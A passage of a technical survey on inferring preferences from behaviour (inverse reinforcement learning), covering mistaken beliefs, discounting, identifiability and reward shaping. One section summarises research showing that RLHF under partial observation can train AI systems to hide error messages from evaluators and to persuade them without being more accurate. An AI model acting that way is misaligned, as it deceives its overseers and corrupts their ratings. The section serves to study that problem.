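Game theory predicts that a server who mixes directions in equilibrium has the same chance of winning the game with each one, since otherwise the server could win more often by using the better one more. Anderson and colleagues rejected this prediction for most of the elite players they analysed. They then calculated the best serve for every score, taking into account the directions of the previous two first serves. They estimated that the best strategy would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. Tennis scoring magnifies small advantages, so a server who goes from winning 50% of points to 55% goes from winning 50% of games to 62.3%.

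To find out why players do not serve this way, the researchers fitted three models, which assumed that the server was trying to win the current serve, the current point, or the whole service game. The current-point model usually fitted best. Under it, the players chose almost optimally given their beliefs, but their beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths were wrong. The whole-game model nearly always failed, because it could explain the serves only if the players were far too pessimistic. The beliefs an analyst recovers therefore depend on the assumed planning horizon, even when the reward is held fixed.

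An analyst who assumed rational expectations would have to attribute the same serves to Nadal's preferences, and would infer that he likes serving in certain directions enough to lose games for it.

The evidence for mistaken beliefs is not settled. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) analysed nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates conformed remarkably closely to equilibrium theory, and women's somewhat less neatly. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result to treating the service game as a connected sequence and allowing for the effect of recent serves. Their estimates of large gains also depend on the receiver not adapting, and they do not advise players to adopt the calculated strategies, which a receiver would eventually learn to anticipate. The inferred beliefs also depend on the assumed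 reward, since if a server enjoys hitting an ace or dislikes aiming at an opponent's body, this method will record that taste as a false belief.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used known rewards to learn what people believe about a machine's controls. They assumed that a user chooses well according to an internal model of how the machine responds, which may be wrong. Their algorithm takes the user's actions on several tasks with known reward functions and searches for one internal model that makes the actions likely in all of them. It uses the ordinary value equation and softmax choice, with the user's beliefs in place of the real transition function.

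Observing one task is not enough to infer a user's internal model of what the buttons do. If the user is always trying to reach the same target, any button press is consistent with the user expecting every button to lead straight there. With several targets, the same internal model has to account for presses aimed at different places.

Reddy and colleagues first tested this on simulated users in a 7-by-7 grid. The users were wrong about what the buttons did, so one might press "left" and move down. Standard IRL, which assumed that the users knew, failed to learn their rewards. When the researchers first learned the users' beliefs from known tasks and then gave those beliefs to the same IRL method, it recovered accurate rewards. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs jointly did better than random but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Owain Evans and colleagues, however, have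 had some success with joint inference in small problems.

The researchers then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed and seemed to underestimate gravity. Using the algorithm, the researchers found that the players' actions would have made more sense if the game had been running more slowly. They used this finding to build an assistant that inferred from each button press where the player expected the craft to go, then fired whichever thrusters would take it closest to that point under the real physics.

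Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, and the order varied between people. They landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less with help. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, and agreement with "I landed between the flags" rose from 1.92 to 4.00.

This is good evidence that the inferred model was useful, but weaker evidence that it described what the players believed, because nobody could check it against their actual beliefs. A player who understands the physics but reacts late might also behave as if the game were slower, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version to save effort. Only the simulation, not the study with people, tested whether correcting for beliefs improves inferred rewards. The method also needs tasks with known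 rewards, and the researchers found that learning the right beliefs without such tasks was usually too difficult.

### Why uncertain choices can reveal more

Incomplete information sounds like a pure nuisance for a learner. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that it can help. Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient costs $c$ and failing to treat a sick one costs $1-c$, where $c$ lies between 0 and 1. If the patient is having a heart attack with probability $q$, the expected costs are

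$$\text{treat: } c(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{do not treat: } (1-c)q$$

Treating is at least as good as not treating when $q \geq c$. The doctor's preference therefore sets a threshold, which the learner can find by looking at where the decisions switch. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 20%, and no one below that, considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

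Now suppose a perfect test tells the doctor which patients are having heart attacks. Every $q$ is then either 0 or 1, so doctors make the same decisions whatever their value of $c$. Nobody could learn the trade-off from these decisions, however many they observed.

How many uncertain decisions the learner needs depends on how many patients fall near the threshold. Let $p_c$ be roughly the density of patients there. To find $c$ to within $\epsilon$, with at most a probability $\delta$ of missing by more, it is enough to observe

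$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $p_c = 1$, then 74 decisions will locate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, the number is 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

Uncertainty also helps with some imperfect decision makers. Suppose the doctor treats at a 20% risk but never looks at the heart tracing. The learner, which does use the tracing, sees the doctor treat a patient with a 2% risk and send home one with a 40% risk, which no threshold can explain. If the learner knows that the doctor ignores the tracing, it can recalculate each risk without it and recover the 20% threshold. Otherwise, it must also infer which data the doctor ignores, and the theorem for this case requires more data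 and a further technical condition. Its bound on the number of decisions needed grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ when $\epsilon$ is small, so halving the margin of error roughly quadruples the bound.

These results still rely on rational expectations. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor and the learner both know the true relation between symptoms and heart attacks. The doctor may ignore some of the data but interprets the rest correctly. A doctor with the same 20% threshold who believes that every risk is twice its true value would start treating patients whose true risk is 10%. The learner would then conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

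The same problem arises when the method is used, as Laidlaw and Russell propose, to check whether doctors apply different thresholds to patients with and without insurance. A difference could mean that a doctor cares less about one group or is wrong about how sick its members tend to be, and the two call for different remedies. The theory also assumes that people minimise expected cost, but Laidlaw and Russell note that real decisions under risk may not follow that rule.

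### Agents that are still learning

All of these methods assume that the agent's beliefs stay fixed during observation, but people often learn while being observed. A person new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, and a learner that treats those early choices as settled preferences will infer the wrong preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what can be inferred in such cases. In their set-up, the agent experiences the rewards of its actions, but the learner sees only the actions. They consider two assumptions about how the agent improves.

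The weaker assumption is that the agent has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average regret per step falls towards zero. Regret is the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collected. In a problem with a single state, the learner can then do well by guessing that the agent's most recent action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 plus the agent's regret.

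That guarantee covers only the best action. A viewer who watches thrillers every night has no regret if they love thrillers and dislike everything else, and also none if they enjoy all genres equally. No method can tell from the viewing record which is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the learner's error about the reward values can therefore keep growing in proportion to the number of observations.

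The stronger assumption is that the agent chooses by softmax on its current estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate approaches the truth quickly enough. The agent then takes the better of the inferior actions more often, so how often it takes each one gives information about that action's reward. The learner counts how often the agent took each action and finds the reward function that would produce those frequencies under softmax choice.

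Suppose thrillers are worth 1.39 more than comedies, so that a viewer who knew this would choose them 80% of the time. The viewer doesn't know this for the first 20 evenings and picks at random, but knows it from then on. After 100 evenings, the expected share of thrillers is 74%, from which the learner infers a difference of 1.05. After 1,000 evenings, the share is 79.4% and the inferred difference is 1.35, because the early choices make up a smaller part of the data.

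Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the agent's accumulated error about the rewards grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, then with high probability the learner's accumulated error grows only slightly faster, like $\sqrt{T \log T}$, and its average error shrinks towards zero. The bound gets worse in proportion to how rare the rarest action is, so it provides little information about options that the agent almost never takes. In problems with many states, the guarantee applies to the action values $Q$, which combine the immediate reward with the value of what follows, so the learner must still work out the reward itself.

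The learner also has to know how noisy the agent's choices are. It is an open question whether the results hold for rewards that vary at random. For softmax agents, the paper only conjectures that the learner can match the agent's choice probabilities and best action at a similar rate. But the most demanding assumption is that the agent's estimates converge to the truth. If Anderson and colleagues are right, tennis professionals still misjudge their serves after years of practice with a lot of money at stake, and more data from agents like them would make the learner more certain of a wrong answer.

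### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The agent whose beliefs matter can also be a person judging someone else's work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate what an AI system does, a learner infers a reward function from their judgements, and developers then train the system to score well on that function. If the evaluators did not see everything the system did, their judgements reflect what they believe happened.

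Leon Lang and colleagues analysed this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In one of their examples, an AI system installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The system can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log ends after a driver is installed, the system may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install the next program, failed and hidden the error. The model represents the evaluator by the probability they give to each sequence of events that could have produced the log.

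Some invented values show how the ratings go wrong. Let a working installation be worth 1, a failed one −1 and stopping early 0, and suppose the second installation works half the time. If the system leaves errors visible, its average rating is 0. If it hides them, the evaluator still rates successes 1, but the log of a failure now looks like the log of stopping early. An evaluator who suspects a hidden error with probability 0.1 rates that log −0.1, so the average rating rises to 0.45.

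Hiding the errors does not improve the installations. But a learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will infer that people value having errors hidden from them, and training on that reward function teaches the system to hide more errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF produces systems that make their performance look better than it is or sacrifice performance to make a good impression.

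A learner that models the evaluator's belief can sometimes undo the error. If it knows that the evaluator suspects a hidden failure 10% of the time, it can divide the rating of −0.1 by 0.1 and recover the true value of −1. If it wrongly assumes 20%, it infers −0.5. If the evaluator never suspects anything, the rating is 0 however bad the failure was, so the learner cannot recover the true value from these ratings. The learner may also need a separate estimate of the evaluator's suspicion for each kind of log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* points out that an evaluator could be more suspicious of an empty log than of one that stops after a successful step.

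Later work suggests that this problem arises in practice. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF made language models better at convincing evaluators working under time limits that the models' answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. In 2025, Lang and Patrick Forré proposed modelling evaluators' beliefs explicitly, and suggested that the internal representations of large AI models might stand in for those beliefs. They described the proposal as preliminary. The learner would still depend on a model of what people believe, which it could check only against what they say and do.

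## Specifying how far ahead the agent plans

An agent can predict the results of its actions exactly and still give little weight to those that come late. The learner has to assume how much a delay matters to the agent, and this assumption can change an inferred reward a thousandfold.

Suppose that a student with a free hour studies half the time and relaxes half the time. Studying costs 1 unit now and brings a reward $R$ ten steps later, while relaxing is worth 0. Under softmax choice, a rate of 50% means that the student values the two options equally:

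$$-1 + \gamma^{10} R = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = \gamma^{-10}$$

| Assumed discount factor | Weight on a reward ten steps away | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 2.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1,024 |
| 0 (no foresight) | 0 | Unknown, and studying must cost nothing |

Each row predicts a rate of exactly 50%, so all four fit the record equally well. With no foresight, the reward adds nothing to the value of studying, so the learner can explain the studying only by concluding that it costs nothing. A learner that knew studying costs 1 could reject this row, because the row would then predict a rate of 27%. It could not choose among the other three rows, however long it watched, even though they would predict different rates (52%, 83% and practically 100%) if the reward came after one step instead of ten.

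### Forms of discounting

A discount function $d(t)$ gives the weight that an agent now puts on a reward $t$ steps away. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider three examples:

- Exponential discounting, $d(t) = \gamma^t$, which nearly all IRL methods assume.
- Hyperbolic discounting, $d(t) = 1/(1+kt)$, where a larger $k$ means more impatience.
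- A hard cut-off, where $d(t)$ is 1 up to $n$ steps ahead and 0 after that.

In the student example, hyperbolic discounting with $k = 1$ puts a weight of 1/11 on the reward, so the learner infers $R = 11$. With a cut-off at ten steps or more, the learner infers $R = 1$, and a shorter cut-off gives the same result as no foresight.

The forms also imply different behaviour over time. An exponential discounter reduces a reward's weight by the same fraction for every step of delay, so if it prefers a large late reward to a small early one, it still does as both get closer. For a hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1$, the first step of delay halves a reward's weight, but waiting eleven steps instead of ten reduces it by only 8%. It may choose the large late reward while both are far off, then change its mind when the small one is within reach. People show these reversals in experiments, which is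 an important reason why many behavioural scientists think hyperbolic discounting describes them better. The economist Robert Strotz traced the reversals to the discount function in 1955, and exponential discounting is the only form that never produces them.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym example. An agent at home can buy a membership (−1) or do nothing (0). Once it has a membership, it can exercise (−16) and enjoy the benefits one step later (30), or go home (0). With $k = 1$, buying a membership and exercising is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ from the start, so it looks better than staying at home. Once the agent has the membership, though, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home looks better.

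The modeller also chooses how the agent handles this conflict. A resolute agent sticks to the plan it made at the start. A naive agent makes a new plan at every step and never expects to change its mind. A sophisticated agent foresees what it will do later and takes that into account. The table compares these three agents with an exponential agent and an agent that looks one step ahead, all with the same rewards and no noise.

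| Agent | At home | With a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Buys | Exercises |
| Hyperbolic, resolute | Buys | Exercises |
| Hyperbolic, naive | Buys | Goes home |
| Hyperbolic, sophisticated | Does not buy | Would go home |
| Cut-off after one step | Does not buy | Would exercise |

The agent with the cut-off reverses its preference in the opposite direction from the naive agent. At home, it plans far enough ahead to count the fee and the exercise but not the benefits, so it doesn't buy a membership. If somebody gave it one, the benefits would fall within the cut-off and it would exercise.

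A learner that assumes exponential discounting will infer the wrong preferences for several of these agents. When it sees the naive agent buy a membership and go home, no discount factor can explain the fee, so it has to conclude that the agent likes owning a membership. The sophisticated agent stays at home, so a learner that knows the two costs and assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ will infer that the benefits of exercise are worth at most $(1 + 14.4)/0.81 = 19$ to this agent, when they are worth 30.

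### Alice's nine days

Steinhardt and Evans worked through a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days in which to do a somewhat tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of −1, or waits, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward $R$, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day she has put off the task. After the deadline, she can no longer get the reward. She waits for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

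An agent with exponential discounting would not do this. Suppose the reward arrives the day after the work. Delaying both by a day multiplies their combined value, $-1 + \gamma R$, by $\gamma$. The agent should therefore work immediately if that value is positive and never work if it is negative.

A naive hyperbolic discounter behaves differently. Take $k = 1$ and $R = 2.5$, and ignore the tiny penalty:

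$$\text{work today: } -1 + \frac{2.5}{2} = 0.25 \qquad\qquad \text{work tomorrow: } -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2.5}{3} = 0.33$$

Alice therefore plans to work tomorrow. The next day she faces the same comparison and puts the task off again. On the ninth day she can no longer postpone it, and she works because 0.25 is better than nothing. Throughout, she values finishing the task two and a half times as much as avoiding the work.

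Steinhardt and Evans used two Bayesian models to infer $R$ from Alice's choices, adding one day of data at a time. Both models were given the disutility of work. The "Optimal" model assumed that she chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. The "Possibly Discounting" model allowed that she might instead be a hyperbolic discounter with an unknown degree of impatience.

By day 6, the Optimal model assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to Alice than the effort. It predicts that she would have finished on the first day if the task were worth the effort to her, and would keep waiting otherwise. The Possibly Discounting model never did, because under that model the waiting could also be procrastination.

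When Alice finally did the work, the Optimal model's estimate of $R$ jumped back close to the prior. Under this model, a noiseless Alice would have worked on day 1 or never, so only very noisy choices could explain why she worked after a delay. Such choices carry little information about rewards, as in the café example with $\sigma = 10$, so the learner had to discard most of what it had inferred from the first eight days.

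The recovery is less reassuring than it looks, because the learner has replaced a false conclusion about Alice's preferences with a false one about how she chooses. It would predict that she will do her next paper on a random day, although she will probably leave it to the last day again. If the record had ended on day 6, as many records do, the learner would still be confident in its original mistake about her preferences. Steinhardt and Evans note that the gap between the models would be wider with a later deadline.

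Alice is a made-up example, and the Possibly Discounting model includes the exact bias she illustrates. Her case shows how a wrong assumption about discounting can mislead a learner, but not how often this happens with real people.

### What a correct discount function leaves open

Skalse and Abate show that even a learner with the right form of discounting generally recovers too little about the rewards to determine what the agent should do if future rewards were discounted in any other way.

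They studied softmax versions of the naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. A softmax policy depends only on the differences between the values of the actions in each state, so adding the same amount to all of those values doesn't change the policy. For naive and sophisticated agents, they proved that two reward functions imply the same policy exactly when their action values differ by an amount that depends only on the state. They could not extend the result to resolute agents, whose choices may depend on how much time has passed.

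Exponential agents leave the same kind of ambiguity, but in their case it does not affect which policy is best. A softmax agent most often chooses the action with the highest value, so an exponential agent's choices reveal the best policy at its own discount factor, while a hyperbolic agent's choices reveal only what looks best to a hyperbolic discounter.

The gym example shows the difference. Both reward functions below give a naive hyperbolic agent with $k = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$ exactly the same policy. The agent buys a membership 73% of the time and, if it has one, exercises 27% of the time.

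| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy benefits | Go home | Best plan at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 | Buy and exercise |
| Alternative rewards | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | Buy and go home |

A friend who wanted to help the agent act more patiently would urge it to exercise if it has the original rewards, but leave it alone if it has the alternative ones. The friend could not work out which to do from any record of this agent's choices at the gym, even though the learner's model of the agent is correct.

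Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is nearly universal when the environment always ends after a limited number of steps and the agent has some influence over which states it reaches. For any true reward function, another reward function produces the same policy but has a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless the agent's weight on the next step, $d(1)$, equals the discount factor used to judge what is best. Even then, the problem occurs in some environments if the agent's weights on later steps differ from the exponential ones.

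These theorems show that a rival reward function exists, but not that it is plausible. In the gym example, the rival requires an agent that enjoys paying for a membership, so a learner with good reason to think that people dislike fees could reject it and give the right advice. The paper also leaves open which of the three kinds of agent is most like a person. Skalse and Abate analyse the effect of assuming a wrong parameter, such as the discount factor, in a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

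### When the discount factor can be estimated

Economists have known for decades that choices alone do not reveal an exponential discount factor either. John Rust proved a version of this in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved another in 2002. If the reward function can take any form, the learner can explain the same choices under any discount factor by changing the rewards, as in the student example. Researchers therefore usually pick a plausible discount factor and keep it fixed. Rawat and Rust note a computational reason to avoid very patient agents: the simplest method of solving for an agent's values converges very slowly when the discount factor is close to 1.

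Estimating the discount factor takes outside knowledge about the rewards. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord use one kind of knowledge, exclusion restrictions, which rule out an effect of some variable on the current reward. If the agent responds to a variable that changes only what it can expect later, the agent must be looking ahead.

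The café-goer can serve as an example. Suppose that people who reach an open café order a coffee 95% of the time and otherwise turn back, which is worth 0. With $\sigma = 1$, the coffee is then worth about 3. By the softmax formula for the value of a state, arriving at an open café is worth $\log(e^3 + 1) = 3.05$, and arriving at a closed one is worth 0. The learner does not know how people feel about the walk, but it does know that the walk is the same every day. On days when everyone knows that the café will be open, 85% of people set out. On days when everyone knows that the chance is one half, 59% do. The log-odds of these rates are 1.74 and 0.37. The unknown cost of the walk cancels when the learner takes the difference, which leaves

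$$1.74 - 0.37 = \gamma\,(1 - 0.5) \times 3.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma = 0.90$$

People with no foresight would have set out equally often on both kinds of day. The estimate depends on the people believing what the learner assumes they believe. If they did not know that the café was less likely to be open on some days, they would respond less to the change and seem more impatient than they are.

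With only one step of delay, the equation has a single solution. In longer problems, the equation also contains higher powers of $\gamma$, so more than one value may satisfy it. Abbring and Daljord find that exclusion restrictions generally narrow the discount factor to a finite set of values, leaving aside those near 1.

Knowing something about the shape of the rewards can also help determine the discount factor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) derives equations and inequalities for the discount factor from assumptions economists often make, such as that a reward rises with some quantity, or rises by less with each extra unit. These constraints may determine the discount factor even when they do not fully determine the rewards. The learner also no longer has to fix the reward of one action in advance, as the café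 calculation did for turning back.

Another approach is to compare several agents with the same goal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) try to infer one reward function that all the agents share and a separate discount factor for each agent. Their example is intensive care doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. They treat an aggressive doctor as having a short planning horizon.

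The method relies on counting equations. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ experts, the experts' policies give $KAS$ equations, one for each expert, state and action. For any given set of discount factors, the unknowns are one reward per state and one value per state for each expert, $(K+1)S$ in total. Each additional expert adds more equations than unknowns, so a wrong set of discount factors becomes harder to reconcile with all of them. This works only if the experts face a variety of choices. More students like the one in the opening example would not help, because each would add one equation and one new discount factor.

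Yao and colleagues tested the idea in three small simulated domains with three experts each. They tried all combinations of discount factors at intervals of 0.01, and only the true combination allowed any reward function to reproduce all three policies. When they used only two experts in the simplest domain, every combination fitted perfectly with its own reward function. About 40% of those reward functions did badly when they used them to plan for new tasks.

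Going from two experts to three made a large difference, but the search used the experts' complete policies, which nobody has for real doctors. When the experts' choices contained no noise, a second algorithm ranked the discount factors correctly but did not recover their values. The method also makes the strong assumption that the experts share a goal. A doctor may take patients off the ventilator early because of a short horizon, or because they think time on a ventilator is worse for the patient than their colleagues do. The method will attribute the decision to a short horizon in both cases.

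### Limited foresight in human data

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023), which Rawat and Rust describe as the largest application of IRL, also tested a planning horizon. It modelled a trip as a sequence of road segments. For the first $H$ steps, the simulated traveller makes softmax choices that take all possible paths into account. After that, it follows the best route without error. An infinite $H$ gives maximum entropy IRL, in which every choice is noisy, while $H = 1$ gives the Bayesian IRL of Ramachandran and Amir, in which only the current choice is noisy.

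A horizon of ten steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the maximum entropy method. It improved accuracy over the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers, and the paper uses a significance threshold of $p < 0.122$, looser than the usual 0.05. The much larger gains of 16% and 24% that the paper highlights are relative to a baseline that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns.

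The simulated traveller also looks beyond the ten steps. It always knows its destination and takes the rest of the route into account, since a driver who could see only ten segments ahead would not know which way to turn. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all the nearby options and simplify what lies beyond, which would explain why ten steps worked best. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a difference of 0.4% is weak support for it.

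One detail of the study shows that a model can predict routes more accurately without inferring preferences more accurately. The map wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, which is never closed. The largest model, which has a separate reward for every road segment, learned to give the gated segment a large positive reward. This corrected the route by making up for the error in the map, even though drivers do not value the gate.

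In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the planning depth change from moment to moment. They used records of 52 people crossing simulated roads on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. They started from adversarial IRL, in which one network learns to tell human behaviour from simulated behaviour, and its output provides the reward for training the simulated agent. They trained several simulated agents instead of one, all with the same reward but with different planning depths, from 2 to 10 steps for the pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for the drivers. Another network learned how much weight to give each depth in each state.

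The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's action in situations held out of training.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mix of depths fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mix of depths varies with the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

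Most of the improvement for the pedestrians came from replacing the standard planner with a single five-step one, but for the drivers more of it came from letting the depth vary. Direct imitation, which learns to copy people's actions without inferring any goal, was more accurate than all the IRL models on both tasks.

Kim and colleagues' model made better predictions, but the rewards it inferred were fairly similar to those from standard adversarial IRL. Compared person by person, the two sets of rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Retraining the same model from a new starting point gave rewards that correlated with the original ones at about 0.80 for pedestrians and 0.87 for drivers with their model, and 0.85 and 0.83 with the standard one. Changing the planner therefore altered the inferred rewards only slightly more than retraining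 did for the pedestrians, and about as much for the drivers. The gain in prediction is evidence about how people turn rewards into actions, but it provides little evidence about whether the inferred rewards are right.

The agreement might mean that the rewards are robust to mistakes about planning, but it could also come from an error that both methods share, since they use the same states, the same actions and the same assumption about noise. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would still have been perfect if every reward from one method had been a thousand times the other's. A high average correlation also does not guarantee that the methods agree about rare but important events such as collisions.

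The models also differ less in foresight than their names suggest. Each simulated agent adds up rewards over a different number of steps, then uses a learned estimate for the value of everything after that. If these estimates were exact, planning depth would make no difference to what the agent learned. The Google Maps traveller also takes its destination into account, and neither study compared people with an agent that ignores the distant future.

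Some evidence suggests that the inferred rewards are more than a copy of people's habits. Kim and colleagues divided the road-crossing task into ten kinds of situation, according to where the pedestrian was and how close the cars were. The inferred reward favoured moving forward over standing still in all ten, although people stood still more often than they moved forward in six of them. This is plausible because the game gave points for progress and people waited to avoid being hit. The researchers treat the result as a description of each person within one environment, and they do not claim to have found the true reward function or apply the result to other environments.

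They also looked for signs that the inferred depth reflects something real about a person. More anxious pedestrians varied their depth less, but the correlation was modest (−0.30) and no longer significant after allowing for their scores in the game. More impulsive drivers shifted their depth more near a vehicle, but the link was not significant among pedestrians, and the drivers' shifts reproduced poorly when the researchers retrained the model. Kim and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to change people's foresight deliberately, for example by putting them under time pressure, and see whether the inferred depth changes too.

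### Why snapshots reveal long plans poorly

Even a learner with the right discount function needs records long enough to show the agent carrying out a plan. Steinhardt and Evans point out that such records are scarce. Internet services collect many short observations of different people, but hardly anyone follows one person closely for months. Economists call records of the same people over time panel data, and observations of different people at each point in time repeated cross-section data.

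Steinhardt and Evans explain the difference with election polls that ask different people each time. If support for Hillary Clinton rises by two percentage points after a speech, perhaps 2% of voters switched to her from Donald Trump, or perhaps 6% did and 4% went the other way. The polls cannot show which happened, but interviewing the same voters before and after the speech would.

The same thing happens with plans. In a hypothetical large office of people like Alice, each person has nine days for a task, does it on the last day and then gets another. Their deadlines fall evenly across the calendar, so an observer who looks in on different people each day will always find one in nine of them working. If the observer does not know the deadlines, each person will seem to work with probability 1/9. Softmax choice with $\sigma = 1$ then implies that working is worth $\ln 8 = 2.08$ units less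 than waiting, and the observer will conclude that these people do not care about their tasks.

Following one person for a few weeks would reveal the pattern, and so would knowing the deadlines, because the observer could then see that everyone who is working has reached the last day. Steinhardt and Evans expect that more information about people, such as their demographics, would help to distinguish those with different plans from those at different stages of the same plan, but they doubt that it will always be enough.

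Large internet companies have long records of individual users, but these leave out most of what happens offline. A company may see a student read course notes and Wikipedia every evening for a term. It is much less likely to see the student take the exam, pass the course and get an internship as a result. The record then contains the effort but not the reward, and a learner can easily conclude that the student reads Wikipedia for fun. That conclusion might also predict the student's evenings very well, as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task for a reward on the hundredth.

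## Judging a good fit: why predicting the observed actions does not settle the goal

A learner that wrongly infers that a student studies for fun can still predict how the student spends most evenings. A good fit can mislead for two reasons. First, even when the agent model is correct, many reward functions produce the same behaviour, so a perfect fit does not show which one the agent has. Second, when the agent model is wrong, a false reward function can predict the observed actions better than the true one.

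### Reward functions that fit equally well

Suppose a walker at home can either stay in, which is worth 0, or set off along a path that leads to a gate and then only to a viewpoint. The learner correctly models the walker as making softmax choices with $\sigma = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9. Over a long record, the walker sets off 71% of the time.

One explanation is that the walker values the viewpoint at 1. The reward comes one step after setting off, so setting off is worth 0.9, and softmax choice gives a rate of $e^{0.9}/(e^{0.9}+1) = 71\%$. Another explanation is that the walker doesn't value the viewpoint at all but gets a reward of 0.9 from the first step, perhaps from getting out of the house. Setting off is then also worth 0.9, so the rate is the same.

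Rawat and Rust describe a third explanation, which works for any agent. The learner sets the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of its probability:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

To see why this always fits, suppose that every state has a value of 0. The value of an action is then just its immediate reward, and the softmax formula for the value of a state gives

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\{\log \pi(a \mid s)\} = \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \log 1 = 0$$

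This agrees with the starting assumption, and putting the same rewards into the softmax formula gives back $\pi$. The log-probability reward only restates the agent's habits as preferences. An agent with these rewards has no goals, since no state is worth more than any other.

| Reward function | Setting off | Staying in | Last step, to the viewpoint | Predicted rate of setting off | Rate if the path leads to a dead end |
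|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the viewpoint | 0 | 0 | 1 | 71% | 50% |
| Likes the first step | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 71% | 71% |
| Log-probability | −0.34 | −1.24 | 0 | 71% | 71% |

The last column shows what each reward function predicts if a landslide diverts the path to a dead end, where there is nothing to gain or lose, and the walker knows this. A walker who wanted the viewpoint now has no reason to prefer setting off to staying in, but one who liked the first step will go as often as before. The learner could not have used records from before the landslide to tell which to expect.

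Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the general pattern in 1999 and called it potential-based reward shaping. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. The reward function

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

produces the same policy as $r$. The extra terms work like a loan. The agent receives the discounted potential of a state on the way in and pays the potential back on the way out, so the loan leaves the comparison between actions unchanged. In the walker's case, a potential of 1 at the gate and 0 elsewhere adds 0.9 to the first step and takes 1 from the last, which turns a liking for the viewpoint into a liking for the first step. The log-probability reward is also a shaped version of the true one, with $h(s) = V(s)$.

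For softmax agents, this family contains every reward function that fits. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that for a given discount factor and transition function, any two reward functions with the same policy differ by a potential. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, there are $SA$ unknown rewards, but the policy determines only $S(A-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The one free number left per state is the potential. The ambiguity is larger if the learner does not know how the agent plans, and smaller if it can watch the same agent in several environments.

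The landslide lets us tell apart reward functions that had fitted equally well, because the extra terms cancel only if the agent reaches the state where the earlier gain is offset. After the landslide, a walker with the shaped rewards still collects 0.9 for setting off but never reaches the gate, where the 1 would be subtracted.

### When the wrong goal predicts better

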